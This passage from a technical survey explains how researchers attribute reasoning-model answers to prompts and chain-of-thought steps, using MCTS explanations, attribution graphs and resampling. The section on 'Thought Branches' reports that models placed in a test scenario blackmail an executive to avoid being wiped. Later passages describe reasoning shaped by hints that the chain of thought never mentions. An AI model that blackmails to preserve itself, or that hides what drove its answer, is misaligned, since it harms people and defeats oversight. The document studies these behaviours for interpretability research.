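3. Play the game to the end from there, often with random moves. This is a rollout.
4. Use the result to update the visit count and average result of every move along the path.

A common rule for step 1 picks the move with the highest value of

$$\bar{v}_i + C \sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n_i}}$$

where $\bar{v}_i$ is the move's average result, $n_i$ its visit count, $N$ the visit count of the position and $C$ a constant. With $C$ at 1 and 100 visits in total, a move that averages 0.6 over 80 visits gets 0.84, and one that averages 0.5 over 20 visits gets 0.98. The search tries the second move next because it knows less about it. When the iterations run out, the program typically plays the most visited move.

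The tree contains all the numbers behind the choice, but a list of visit counts means little to most users. Research on explainable search tries to turn such records into reasons. Kowalski, Winands and colleagues (2025) observed in *Towards Explaining Monte-Carlo Tree Search by Using Its Enhancements* that common additions designed to make the algorithm play better also collect information that can explain a move. One addition records when the search has proved that a position is won or lost. Another stores each move's average result across all positions, and a third stores the average result for each pair of a move and its reply.

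They built a program that fills in sentence templates from these statistics, for a system with more than 1,400 games. In a game of Breakthrough, where players race to the far side of the board, the program chose a move that did poorly on average across positions but, according to the statistics for pairs of moves, did very well as a reply to the opponent's last move. In another game, the chosen move led to a proven win in two turns, which was a much stronger reason to play it than its average result.

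Some of the explanations correct the natural assumption that the program plays the move with the highest estimated chance of winning. In Gomoku, where players try to get five stones in a row, it chose a move with an estimate of 55 percent, although 95 other moves had higher estimates, up to 100 percent. The explanation stated that the win estimate had not decided the choice, and cited a statistic that pools results from every simulated game containing the move. The 100 percent estimate probably came from very few simulated games, since the search spent 1,111 of its 4,671 iterations on the chosen move and as few as five on others. Kowalski and colleagues present these explanations as early examples, and did not test whether they help players understand the game or the program better.

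Templates cover only the questions their designers expected. *Toward Template-Free Explainability for Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Lu, Bahavarnia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that lets users ask questions in their own words. A language model identifies the position and move a question concerns, and a rule-based check with human involvement determines whether the recorded tree has enough evidence to answer it. If it does not, the search runs further from that position. The language model then writes an answer from the search statistics.

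The test used 21 questions about FrozenLake, a small grid world in which an agent crosses slippery ice and tries to avoid holes. The language model identified the right position for 20 questions but the right move for only 15. In 15 cases, the final explanation contained all the key facts the researchers looked for. An explanation can contain these facts and still be unsound, as their own sample shows. It justifies moving Left by its higher average value and lower risk, but gives the risk of moving Down as 34.1 percent in one paragraph and 78.4 percent in another. Left has a risk of 58.4 percent, so Down would be safer if the lower figure were correct.

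Extending the tree also changes the question from why the program rejected a move to whether the move was good. If the search tried the move only three times, new rollouts cannot be the reason for the rejection, because the program did not have them. An accurate reply would say that the search stopped trying the move after three poor results, and separately that 500 further rollouts suggest this was a mistake.

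### From board games to text

Tree search over text treats a reasoning step as a move in a game. As in games, explanations of the search can use visit counts, comparisons between sibling branches and the distinction between old and new evidence. Other parts of explainable search depend on features of games that text lacks.

A game has a complete list of legal moves, so "why not that move?" always refers to a move the search could have tried. In text, the branches are only the steps the generator produced. If it never produced the step a user asks about, the tree contains no evidence on that step, which is missing because of the generator's probabilities or chance. A researcher can insert the step by hand and search from there, but then has to report that the original system might never have written it.

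The rules of a game also determine who won. For a finished text, the result can be settled this way only where a reliable checker exists. Bay and Yearick name test suites for code, proof assistants and known numerical answers as the main cases. Elsewhere, a reward model or judge supplies the values, so a branch's average result only averages that scorer's judgments, and the search cannot prove anything. An explanation that cites a branch's high value must then also explain the scorer.

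Statistics across positions are also harder to collect for written reasoning than for games. A move such as E4 to D5 recurs in thousands of simulated games, but a paragraph of reasoning almost never recurs word for word. Two branches may also express the same idea in different words, which splits the idea's visits between them and makes it look less explored than it was. Grouping steps by meaning would help, but the explanation would then depend on how someone chose the groups.

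Replaying a tree search over text after an edit is harder than replaying a fixed set of candidates. Deleting one sentence can change an early score and send later attempts to branches that the original run never explored, so the original run recorded no random numbers for those branches.

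## Tracing an answer back through a fixed chain of thought

One way to find out how a prompt led to a reasoning model's answer is to keep the displayed chain of thought fixed and measure how much each part of the text depends on the parts before it. This takes less compute than a replay. Ordinary attribution scores work on the fixed text without modification, but they can miss most of the prompt's influence, because the prompt affects the answer partly by shaping the chain of thought, and holding the chain fixed excludes that effect.

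### Direct, indirect and total effects

Suppose a reasoning model makes the hotel recommendation in one draw, with no selector. It first writes a single thought, either "location matters most" or "price matters most", and then names a hotel. Sentence A, about the station, affects both steps:

| | With A | Without A |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the location thought | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Chance of X after the location thought | 0.92 | 0.91 |
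| Chance of X after the price thought | 0.02 | 0.01 |

The overall chance of X is $0.2 \times 0.92 + 0.8 \times 0.02 = 0.20$ with A and 0.10 without it, as in the original example, so the total effect of A is 0.10. The direct effect is the drop in the chance of X from deleting A while keeping the thought fixed, which is 0.01 after either thought. To find the indirect effect, we keep A in place when the model answers but draw the thought as if A were absent. The chance of X is then $0.1 \times 0.92 + 0.9 \times 0.02 = 0.11$, so the indirect effect is $0.20 - 0.11 = 0.09$. The direct and indirect effects add up to the total here because the direct effect is the same after both thoughts, but in general they need not.

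If the model wrote the location thought and recommended X, leave-one-out on the answer gives A a score of $\ln(0.92/0.91) = 0.01$, compared with 0.69 without the thought in between. Sentence A now looks irrelevant, even though it made this line of reasoning more likely.

Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability*, observed this in Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, on a task that requires finding several facts in a long text. As the reasoning grew longer, the thoughts' share of the attribution rose from about 80 percent to over 90 percent. The share of relevant input tokens that ranked in the top tenth of the input by attribution fell from 26 percent to below 10 percent. This pilot study used only one example, but the problem should be common, because each new token depends heavily on the text just before it. AT2 can attribute an answer to thoughts, but this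 covers only the last step from input to answer.

### A score for every pair of steps

AttriCoT, a method from IBM Research, scores the thoughts as well as the answer. Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, divide the prompt into $S$ units and the output into $T$ units, such as sentences or reasoning steps. Their structural causal model has one equation for each output unit $y_t$:

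$$\log P(y_t \mid \text{earlier text}) \approx \gamma_t + \sum_{s=1}^{S} \alpha_{s,t}\,\mathbb{1}(x_s) + \sum_{\tau=1}^{t-1} \beta_{\tau,t}\,\mathbb{1}(y_\tau)$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}(\cdot)$ is 1 if a unit is present and 0 if it is absent. The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the importance scores of prompt units and earlier output units. AttriCoT estimates them in three steps:

1. Remove each unit in turn, leaving the rest of the text unchanged.
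2. Run the network over each shortened text and record the average log-probability per token of every remaining output unit.
3. Fit the equations to these numbers by linear regression.

With single removals and no penalty on large coefficients, the regression returns the drop in log-probability that each removal causes. The method needs only $S + T$ forward passes because one pass with a unit removed gives the probabilities at every later position. For a trace with $S = 10$ prompt units and $T = 90$ output units, 100 passes yield 4,905 scores.

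If the thought and the answer are each treated as a single token, AttriCoT would give sentence A a score of 0.69 for the location thought and 0.01 for the answer. The scores now show the missing influence, but under the thought rather than the answer.

Wei and colleagues tested the method on reasoning traces from four open-weight models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. They used a deletion test like the MExGen study's, removing up to a fifth of the units that precede each output unit. One baseline masks a sentence at a time and measures how much the whole next-token distribution shifts. The other prompts a language model to rank the units. The table shows results for Qwen3-8B. Higher is better, and figures are comparable only within a row.

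| Dataset | AttriCoT | Sentence masking | Best prompted ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 166.6 | 161.3 | 72.1 |
| MATH500 (harder mathematics) | 147.6 | 134.4 | 83.1 |
| MMLU-Pro (14 subjects) | 139.6 | 127.6 | 67.0 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 84.9 | 70.3 | 38.9 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 291.7 | 292.4 | 156.2 |

AttriCoT beat both baselines in every row except the last. Its lead over sentence masking is partly due to the choice of test, which measures the same drop in log-probability that AttriCoT estimates.

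Removing one unit at a time misses repeated information, as leave-one-out does on a prompt, and a chain of thought may state the same result several times. A variant that also removes random pairs of units improved the scores by about 1 percent at most. This small gain is weak evidence that single removals are enough, because the variant tries only 100 of the 4,950 pairs in a trace of 100 units. A linear equation also cannot represent an effect that appears only when two units are both missing.

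The prompt's weight relative to earlier thoughts is high in the first steps of a trace, falls, and then rises again to a peak between about halfway and four-fifths of the way through. The peak comes later for harder problems. Wei and colleagues interpret the peak as the model checking its answer against the question, but they have not yet tested this.

### Adding up the paths

An attribution graph combines pairwise scores into paths from the prompt to the answer. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, build one from any existing attribution method. Their framework, CAGE, scores each generated sentence against all the text before it, sets negative scores to zero, and rescales the rest so that each sentence's incoming scores add up to 1. If the matrix $W$ holds these shares, the influence along all paths is

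$$W + W^2 + W^3 + \dots = W(I - W)^{-1}$$

The first term of the series covers direct influence, the second covers paths through one intermediate sentence, and so on. The series is finite because no sentence can influence earlier text.

Suppose a thought draws 0.9 of its score from prompt sentence C and 0.1 from sentence D. The answer draws 0.80 from the thought, 0.05 directly from C and 0.15 directly from D. D is three times as important as C if we count only direct scores. Including the paths through the thought raises C's score to $0.05 + 0.80 \times 0.9 = 0.77$ and D's to $0.15 + 0.80 \times 0.1 = 0.23$.

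Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE on Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. In one test, they inserted irrelevant sentences into arithmetic problems and measured coverage, the fraction of the real sentences that received between half and one and a half times an equal share of the credit. When sentences were scored by removing them one at a time, CAGE's graph raised coverage from 0.23 to 0.43 on Qwen3-8B. The graph improved coverage in 17 of 20 combinations of model and attribution method, and it improved the results of every deletion test.

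Setting negative scores to zero has a drawback: it drops from the graph any sentence that counted against a thought. But Walker and Ewetz found that keeping negative scores made the explanations worse, because positive and negative influences cancelled out along the paths. They describe CAGE as an abstraction for tracing influence, not a reading of the network's internal computation.

FlashTrace, the method that Pan and colleagues propose, follows the paths for a fixed number of steps. It attributes the answer to all earlier text, then takes the thoughts as a new target, weighting each thought token by the score it has just received. The final prompt scores are

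$$w = w^{(0)} + \rho_0\, w^{(1)} + \rho_0 \rho_1\, w^{(2)} + \dots$$

where $w^{(k)}$ holds the prompt's scores after $k$ repeats and $\rho_k$ is the share of credit that went to the thoughts. By default, the method stops after one repeat. If the thoughts take 90 percent of the credit each time, 81 percent is then still on the thoughts, so the final scores are better suited to ranking prompt tokens than to measuring their full influence.

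FlashTrace is fast because it handles all the target tokens together. It took under 20 seconds to attribute a response of 5,000 tokens, while the fastest older method took over 38 minutes. On a task that involves following a chain of ten variable assignments, FlashTrace ranked 51 percent of the relevant tokens in the top tenth of the input, compared with 17 percent for the best older method.

Whether the recursion is responsible for such gains is less clear. Pan and colleagues varied the number of repeats on MoreHopQA, whose questions require several reasoning steps. The deletion score, where lower is better, was 0.127 with no repeats, 0.128 with one and 0.133 with three. The best older method scored 0.146, so FlashTrace's lead on this dataset must come from something else.

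Attention graphs have a further problem, which is that many branches never reach the answer. Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Reasoning Flow?*, remove these branches before tracing anything. Their method first computes how much influence from each token $i$ eventually reaches the answer:

$$h(i) = \sum_{k>i} W_{ik}\, h(k)$$

Here $W_{ik}$ is the attention that token $k$ pays to token $i$, and $h$ is 1 at the answer. The link from $i$ to $k$ gets the weight $W_{ik}\,h(k)/h(i)$. If a token has a link of 0.4 to a dead end and a link of 0.1 to a step that leads to the answer, all its flow goes through the second link.

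To test the graph, the researchers blocked attention to a fifth of the tokens in solutions to school mathematics problems and let the model continue writing. The answer changed in 45.9 percent of cases when they blocked the tokens with the most flow, 29.5 percent when they blocked random tokens and 14.9 percent when they blocked those with the least flow. This is stronger evidence than a deletion score because the model had to produce new text. But the tokens with the most flow are typically punctuation, line breaks, variable names and operators. Blocking them disrupts the structure of the whole text, so the result does not show which idea determined the answer.

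### Tracing through a conversation

In a conversation with an AI agent, the intermediate steps are earlier turns. *Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) gives the example of an airline agent that promises a customer a full refund from travel insurance. A single round of attribution gives the highest score to the turn just before the promise, which confirms the cancellation and does not mention insurance. But the promise depends on an earlier decision about eligibility, which the agent based on the customer's health reason and an insurance record it had looked up.

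Tokengeist traces such a claim backwards:

1. Score every sentence before the claim with an existing attribution method. A turn's score is that of its highest-scoring sentence.
2. Keep the three highest-scoring turns.
3. Stop at any turn that came from the user or the system prompt. If the model wrote the turn, repeat from step 1 with the whole turn as the target. If the turn is the result of a tool, such as a database lookup, move to the turn in which the model called the tool and continue from there.
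4. Stop after eight levels. Then delete every link that scores below 85 percent of the strongest link from the same turn.

The benchmark has 3,970 claims from 685 conversations, each with a reference graph of its sources. The baseline, flat attribution, is the same procedure limited to one level. These results are for Qwen2.5-7B, with plain averages of attention as the scores:

| Conversations | Measure | Flat | Recursive |
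|---|---|---|---|
| ConFETTI (ten kinds of task) | Accuracy of links (F1) | 39.5 | 73.0 |
| ConFETTI | Original sources found (%) | 34.6 | 94.1 |
| TauBench (airline and retail) | Accuracy of links (F1) | 20.6 | 55.0 |
| TauBench | Original sources found (%) | 16.0 | 88.5 |

F1 combines the share of reported links that are correct with the share of correct links reported. The percentage of sources found should be interpreted more cautiously, since a search that visits more turns will find more sources anyway. When Tang and colleagues scored turns only by similarity of meaning, recursion still raised the sources found on TauBench from 39.8 to 76.5 percent, but the accuracy of links reached only 14.7. Recursion therefore gets the search back to the start of the conversation, but it needs a good scoring method to follow the correct links there.

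The fixed rule for tool results accounts for a third to a half of the improvement in links but almost none of the improvement in sources. Language models wrote the reference graphs and people reviewed a sample, so the evaluation scores measure agreement with those annotations. GPT-4.1 generated the TauBench conversations, but the attribution scores came from a smaller model's attention. The resulting trace shows where the information appears in the conversation, which may differ from what GPT-4.1 relied on. In a separate test where Qwen2.5-7B attributed its own text, recursion raised the accuracy of links from 34.7 to 65.0.

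### Tracing through images

Vision-language models split an image into a grid of patches and take these as input tokens alongside the words of the prompt. *Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends path tracing to these models with a method called VTRACE. In one example, an officer's cap mattered to the answer, but direct attribution ranked it 164th of 176 patches. Following the strongest path raised it to 51st, and adding up all paths raised it to 2nd, because the cap influenced the answer through several words in the reasoning.

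Like CAGE, VTRACE sums every path with a matrix formula, so it has no limit on the number of steps. Each link in a path multiplies the path's weight by a constant $\gamma$, which determines how much long paths count. The method makes two adjustments because attribution scores for image patches tend to be lower than those for words. It first subtracts the average patch contribution from each patch's contribution, and does the same for words. It then rescales the patches' total score to match the image's actual effect on the response.

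VTRACE measures that effect by masking the image, the text, and both together, then uses the Shapley formula to split the joint effect between image and text. For example, suppose the response's log-probability falls by 3 without the image, 5 without the text and 6 without either. The image's share is $\tfrac12(3 + 6 - 5) = 2$ and the text's is 4, so the image patches together get a third of the credit.

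The tests compared VTRACE with seven baselines, including FlashTrace and the flow method of Dong and colleagues, on six visual reasoning benchmarks. VTRACE had the best insertion and deletion scores on all six. An insertion test restores the top-ranked tokens to a masked input and measures how quickly the original response becomes probable again. With image and text ranked together, turning off the multi-step paths lowered VTRACE's average insertion score from 0.610 to 0.470. Recursion had only a tiny effect in FlashTrace, although the models, tasks and scoring rules all differ.

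### Scoring the thoughts and the answer together

*DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) avoids recursion by treating the whole response, including the thoughts, as the target. In the hotel example, deleting A lowers the probability of the location thought followed by X from $0.2 \times 0.92 = 0.184$ to $0.1 \times 0.91 = 0.091$. A's score is $\ln(0.184/0.091) = 0.70$, of which 0.69 comes from the drop in the thought's probability.

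DeltaTrace runs the network once on the original prompt and once with the chosen tokens masked, then divides the difference in the response's log-probability among those tokens in one backward pass. For each operation, this pass uses the change in output between the two runs divided by the change in input, because gradients would not add up to the full difference. For example, if an operation squares its input and the input goes from 1 to 3, the gradient at 3 is 6, which predicts an increase of 12. The ratio is $8/2 = 4$, which gives the correct increase of 8. A negative score means that the word made the response less likely.

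On Qwen3-8B, DeltaTrace had a lower deletion score than FlashTrace on MoreHopQA (0.070 against 0.128) and on mathematics problems (0.232 against 0.349). FlashTrace did better on the three tasks that require looking up several separate items.

The drawback is that the target includes the wording of the thoughts. An instruction to reason in French would get a very high score on a French chain of thought, even if the model would have reached the same answer by reasoning in English. The deletion tests for FlashTrace, DeltaTrace and VTRACE have the same weakness, because they measure the probability of the thoughts and the answer together.

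### The thoughts the model did not write

All these attribution scores describe a single text and take little compute. They work well for finding where a wrong number entered a long trace, or which document an agent's claim came from. But they don't measure a sentence's total effect on the answer, because that also depends on other chains of thought the model could have written.

A small change to the hotel example shows why. Suppose the price thought also usually leads to X, with a chance of 0.91 when A is present and 0.90 when it is absent. Deleting A now lowers the overall chance of X only from 0.912 to 0.901, a total effect of about 0.01 instead of 0.10. The displayed text still contains the location thought, and every probability along that text is unchanged, so AttriCoT would again give A scores of 0.69 and 0.01, and DeltaTrace would again give it 0.70.

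Removing the location thought from the trace would not reveal the difference either, because the network would then answer after a gap in the text rather than after the price thought. Finding out what the model would have written instead requires regenerating the steps.

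## Resampling to find which reasoning steps mattered

A researcher cuts the reasoning text at some point, has the model write many continuations (rollouts) from there, and counts how often each final answer appears. The researcher can then compare rollouts that start just before a step with rollouts that start just after it to see how much that step changed the chance of each answer.

In the hotel example, 20 percent of the rollouts started before the first thought recommend X, compared with 92 percent of those started after the location thought, so writing that thought raised the chance of X by 72 percentage points. In the altered version, where the price thought also usually leads to X, the figures are 91.2 and 92 percent, so it hardly mattered which thought the model wrote. Methods that keep the trace fixed could not distinguish the two versions.

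Each rollout draws fresh random numbers, so the 72 points are an average over all the ways the text could have continued. We can't tell from this average whether this particular run would have ended in Y after the price thought. Finding out requires replaying the run with the recorded noise.

### Forking tokens

Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, applied the method to single tokens. They took one answer from GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, and did the following at every position:

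1. List up to ten tokens that the model could have written there with a probability of at least 5 percent.
2. Insert each one in turn and sample 30 continuations.
3. Have a second model extract the final answer from each continuation.

This gives a distribution of final answers, $o_{t,w}$, for each token $w$ at position $t$. Averaging over the tokens gives the outcome distribution at that position:

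$$o_t = \sum_w p(w \mid \text{text before } t)\; o_{t,w}$$

The researchers used two statistical tests to find forking tokens, where a different choice leads to very different answers. A change-point test finds positions where the answer distribution $o_t$ shifts abruptly in the text the model wrote. A survival test also considers tokens the model could have written but didn't. It estimates the chance of sampling the whole text without drawing a token that shifts the distribution greatly, for example from an even split between two answers to 92% against 8%.

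One question required the model to identify an American actress born on June 19, 1972. The correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most likely one until the model wrote "Mia", and then almost all the probability moved to Mia Sara, who was born on June 19, 1967. Some tokens that looked unimportant also changed the most likely answer. In an arithmetic problem, it depended on whether the model continued a phrase with an opening parenthesis or with "by".

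Each of the seven tasks had 30 questions. The share of answers with at least one change point ranged from none for coin-flip puzzles to 63 percent for a task that required joining the last letters of names. The average survival rate was between 0.13 and 0.33. Even the coin-flip answers had a rate of only 0.20, because the model had many small chances to draw a token that would have changed the result.

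### Which kinds of sentence matter

A single token is a very small unit in a chain of thought thousands of tokens long, so in *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) resampled from the start of each sentence. They used a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek and ten mathematics problems that it solved between 25 and 75 percent of the time. For each problem, they took one correct and one incorrect chain of thought and generated 100 rollouts per sentence.

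The simplest measure compares the answers before and after a sentence $S$. But some of the rollouts that start before $S$ will write the same sentence again, or one that means the same, and this dilutes the comparison. Bogdan and colleagues leave those rollouts out. Their counterfactual importance is

$$\text{importance}(S) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl[\,p(A' \mid T \not\approx S)\;\|\;p(A)\,\bigr]$$

Here $p(A)$ is the distribution of final answers with $S$ in place, $T$ is the sentence that replaces $S$, $A'$ is the answer that follows $T$, and $T \not\approx S$ means that they differ in meaning. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. In the hotel example, the location thought reappears in a fifth of the rollouts. Excluding these rollouts lowers the comparison figure for X from 20 to 2 percent and raises the importance of the thought from 1.54 to 2.38.

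Earlier studies often interrupted the model after each sentence and forced it to answer immediately. By that measure, calculations matter most. With resampling, the most important sentences are those that state a plan or express doubt and backtrack. Calculations matter less because an earlier plan often makes them inevitable.

In one problem, the model must find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first heads towards 20, which wrongly includes a leading zero. In sentence 13 it starts to convert the number to decimal, and the share of rollouts that reach the correct answer, 19, rises sharply. Forcing an answer at that point doesn't reveal the sentence's effect, because the model has not yet done the conversion.

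The filter for meaning is a weak point. It uses a small embedding model and treats two sentences as different if their similarity is below 0.8, the median in the dataset. About half of all replacements therefore count as different, however similar they are. Embeddings can also rate two sentences as close when they differ only in a number, which may be the difference that matters in mathematics. Bogdan and colleagues warn that the estimate becomes unreliable when fewer than about ten of the 100 replacements pass the filter. This is most likely for calculations, which the model tends to rewrite in similar ways.

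They compared the results with two methods based on the model's attention. One finds attention heads that concentrate on a few earlier sentences and scores each sentence by the attention it receives from them. These scores had a rank correlation of 0.22 with the sentences' effects on later sentences, as measured by resampling. The other method blocks all attention to a sentence and measures how the predictions for later sentences change. Its results had a correlation of 0.20 with the resampling results, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart.

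Some disagreement is expected, because blocking attention measures direct effects and resampling measures total effects. But the agreement is too weak for one method to replace another. For example, sentences that check earlier work receive a lot of attention from the selected heads, but resampling them has little effect on the answer.

### Keeping an idea out of the whole chain

Removing a sentence does not always remove the idea, because the model may write it again a few lines later. Suppose the hotel system can write several thoughts. When another sentence replaces the location thought, 60 percent of rollouts return to location later and recommend X 90 percent of the time. The rest never mention location and recommend X 5 percent of the time. Removing the sentence therefore lowers the chance of X from 92 percent to 56 percent, a much smaller drop than the one to 5 percent when the idea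 never returns.

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) developed two measures for this problem in *Thought Branches*. They argue that a single chain of thought is not enough to show what caused an answer, because a reasoning model draws each chain from a distribution of possible ones. They also argue that averaging over a handful of runs is not enough to support causal claims.

Their first measure, resilience, counts how often an idea comes back:

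1. Resample from the position of the target sentence.
2. Find the sentence in the new text that is closest in meaning to the target.
3. If it is similar enough, add 1 to the count, move to that sentence and resample from there.
4. Stop when nothing similar appears, or after a set number of rounds.

The second measure, counterfactual++ importance, uses only rollouts in which the idea never returns:

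$$\text{importance++}(S_i) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl[\,p(A' \mid T_j \not\approx S_i \text{ for all } j \ge i)\;\|\;p(A)\,\bigr]$$

The only change from the earlier formula is that every later sentence $T_j$, not just the immediate replacement, must differ in meaning from the original sentence.

Macar and colleagues used these measures on a test scenario adapted from research at Anthropic. The model plays Alex, an AI assistant that reads a company's email and learns that an executive, Kyle, is having an affair and will wipe Alex at 5 p.m. Some models threaten to expose him. The researchers took four open-weight reasoning models, collected 20 chains of thought that led to blackmail from each, and generated 100 rollouts per sentence. A smaller OpenAI model classified the outcomes, from acceptance to explicit blackmail.

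Sentences in the chains such as "My primary goal is survival", which look like an obvious motive, had the lowest resilience in all four models and disappeared after one to four rounds. Their counterfactual++ importance was also negligible, at about 0.001 to 0.003. With only two outcomes and a 50% blackmail rate, a value of 0.002 would correspond to a change of about 3 percentage points. Inserting extra statements about survival into the chains also had almost no effect on the blackmail rate.

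This is good evidence that writing such sentences did little to cause the blackmail. It is weaker evidence about the motive, because the emails about the wipe stay in the prompt and the model can respond to them without mentioning survival. Macar and colleagues call the result a null finding and accept that a model's internal state may differ from its text.

Sentences that formulate a plan had higher counterfactual++ importance, but the measure may exaggerate their effect. A chain that ends in blackmail will usually mention the plan somewhere, so keeping only rollouts without the plan mostly selects rollouts without blackmail. The score can then be high even if the original sentence had little influence. This bias raises scores, so it cannot explain the low scores for self-preservation sentences.

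### Edited and resampled sentences

A common way to test a chain of thought is to insert a sentence and see whether the answer changes. Macar and colleagues compared four sources for the inserted sentence, which might, for example, express doubt or raise an ethical concern. They wrote some sentences by hand and copied others from a different model's chains or from the same model's chains in a different context. For the fourth source, they sampled many possible next sentences at the point of insertion and kept one with the intended meaning.

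Sentences from the first three sources barely changed how often the models chose blackmail or whistleblowing. Resampled sentences had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated the behaviour. The researchers also classified the text right after the inserted sentence. The table shows how often the model ignored the sentence and how often it changed its plan. In the remaining cases, it acknowledged the sentence but kept its plan.

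| Source of the sentence | Blackmail: no effect | Blackmail: new plan | Whistleblowing: no effect | Whistleblowing: new plan | Mathematics: no effect | Mathematics: new plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.5% | 64.7% | 14.0% | 78.5% | 9.2% | 64.7% |
| Another model | 26.1% | 64.2% | 25.7% | 70.5% | 24.2% | 49.9% |
| Same model, other context | 27.6% | 62.0% | 17.8% | 77.8% | 22.5% | 48.6% |
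| Resampled | 11.4% | 67.4% | 7.1% | 87.4% | 32.3% | 55.1% |

In the blackmail scenario, handwritten sentences changed the immediate plan almost as often as resampled ones. Their weak effect on the final decision suggests that the model later returned to its original plan. In mathematics, by contrast, the model ignored handwritten sentences least often, so the advantage of resampling depends on the kind of task.

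Resampled sentences may also work better because they are more specific. "Actually, I'm not sure about this" could refer to anything, whereas a sentence sampled in context, such as "However, that's speculative", follows a particular idea about Kyle's passcode. The researchers also had an AI agent choose insertions using the model's token probabilities, but these still had less effect than resampled sentences, so making an insertion more probable is not enough to match the effect of resampling.

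### Hints that the chain never mentions

Sometimes the chain of thought omits something in the prompt that influenced the answer. Macar and colleagues gave a reasoning model multiple-choice questions with a hint favouring a wrong option, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is B. They ran each question 100 times with the hint and 100 times without, then selected 40 questions on which the hint raised the chance of the wrong answer by at least 10 percentage points. For each question, they picked a chain of thought that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

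Macar and colleagues then removed the hint from the prompt, gave the model the first few sentences of that chain of thought, and let it finish 100 times. They repeated this with more and more of the chain to see how the hint's influence builds up. The share of rollouts that gave the hinted answer usually rose gradually, with no single sentence responsible. The model also wrote "Wait" 30 percent less often when the prompt contained a hint. They call this nudged reasoning, in which the hint slightly biases many choices about what to recall and when to backtrack.

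The experiment shows that the text alone can keep the answer biased after the hint is removed. It does not show how much of the gradual rise is due to the hint, because the researchers selected chains that ended in the wrong answer. A chain that reached the same answer without a hint would probably also make that answer more likely as it went on.

A second experiment examined how Qwen3-8B decides whether to interview a job applicant. For each of eight résumés, the researchers varied only the name, to suggest a Black woman, a Black man, a white woman or a white man. They generated 500 chains per version and resampled once from each sentence. They then grouped sentences with similar meanings and averaged the change in the chance of a "yes" over each group. This spreads the rollouts over many chains, so it measures the typical effect of a type of sentence rather than its effect in one chain.

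For most of the résumés, the sentence that most increased the chance of a "yes" was one stating that the question was only whether to interview the candidate. It raised that chance by up to 7.5 percentage points. For one résumé, mentioning that the candidate was bilingual lowered the chance of a "yes" by 5.9 points. The sentence "Therefore, the answer is no" preceded a rejection 99 percent of the time but had almost no effect, because the earlier text had already determined the decision.

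On average, differences in which sentences appeared statistically accounted for 77.5 percent of the difference in decisions between Black women and white men. This estimate comes from a regression rather than resampling, so it depends on the usual assumption that nothing else explains both the sentences and the decision.

### How the answer settles

Researchers can also follow the answer through the whole chain. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measure a step's importance by its advantage, a term from reinforcement learning:

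$$\text{advantage} = P(\text{original answer} \mid \text{text with the step}) - P(\text{original answer} \mid \text{text before it})$$

The 72 points for the location thought are an advantage. An advantage has a sign, unlike a divergence, so it shows whether a step made the answer more or less likely.

In one geometry problem, the model wrote two similar-looking steps about a possible mistake. The first mentioned a possible error in the problem setup and did not change the chance of the final answer. The second mentioned a possible error in the coordinates of point A and identified a wrong sign, which raised the chance from about 52 to 94 percent. Language models used to judge the importance of steps from their text did better than a simple baseline, but their accuracy was far below the maximum possible given the noise in the measurements.

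This study used 50 rollouts at each point, so the standard error of an advantage can be as large as 0.1. Testing each step separately at the usual 5 percent level would produce about 15 false alarms in a chain of 300 steps with no real effects. Du and colleagues therefore fit a series of flat segments to the whole chain and look for jumps between them. They call a step consequential if there is at least a 95 percent probability that its advantage is above 0.1 or below -0.1.

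Such steps were rare in small Qwen3 models solving mathematics problems. Most chains for hard competition problems contained at least one, but many chains for easy problems had none. With thinking mode on, 61 percent of responses were likely to be correct from the first step onwards, compared with 24 percent with it off. Much of the improvement therefore came from problems the model was already likely to solve, rather than from discoveries along the way.

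When more than two answers are possible, the probability of one answer leaves out which others it is competing with. Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Distribution Trajectories*, record the probability of every answer at regular points in the chain. Their measures describe how many answers are still in contention, how often the leader changes, how far the distribution moves, and when one answer passes a threshold such as 80 percent and stays above it. The distance between two successive distributions is the total variation,

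$$J_k = \tfrac12 \sum_a \lvert p_{k+1}(a) - p_k(a) \rvert$$

where $p_k(a)$ is the probability of answer $a$ at point $k$. Adding up these distances gives the length of the path.

Two chains could both start with a 0.2 chance of hotel X and rise to 0.5, after which the first rises to 0.8 and the second falls back to 0.2. The model's uncertainty, measured by entropy, is the same in both chains at every point, and both have a path length (the total movement in probability) of 0.6. But the chance of X ends 0.6 higher in the first chain and unchanged in the second, so only the first chain changed which hotel was likely.

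These records also separate errors of reasoning from bad luck in sampling. In what the researchers call an escape, the right answer is the most likely one at first but not at the end. In a stochastic miss, the right answer is still the most likely at the end, but the sampler produces a wrong one. Blaming a particular sentence for a stochastic miss would be misleading.

They tested sixteen open-weight models on four sets of questions. Higher temperatures delayed commitment to an answer, while models trained to follow instructions committed earlier than versions without that training. On every measure, chains by the same model on the same task differed more from each other than the averages for different models or tasks did. Some of this variation is noise, because they sampled only 16 continuations at each point. If two answers stayed equally likely throughout, random error alone would create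 an apparent change of about 0.14 between one point and the next.

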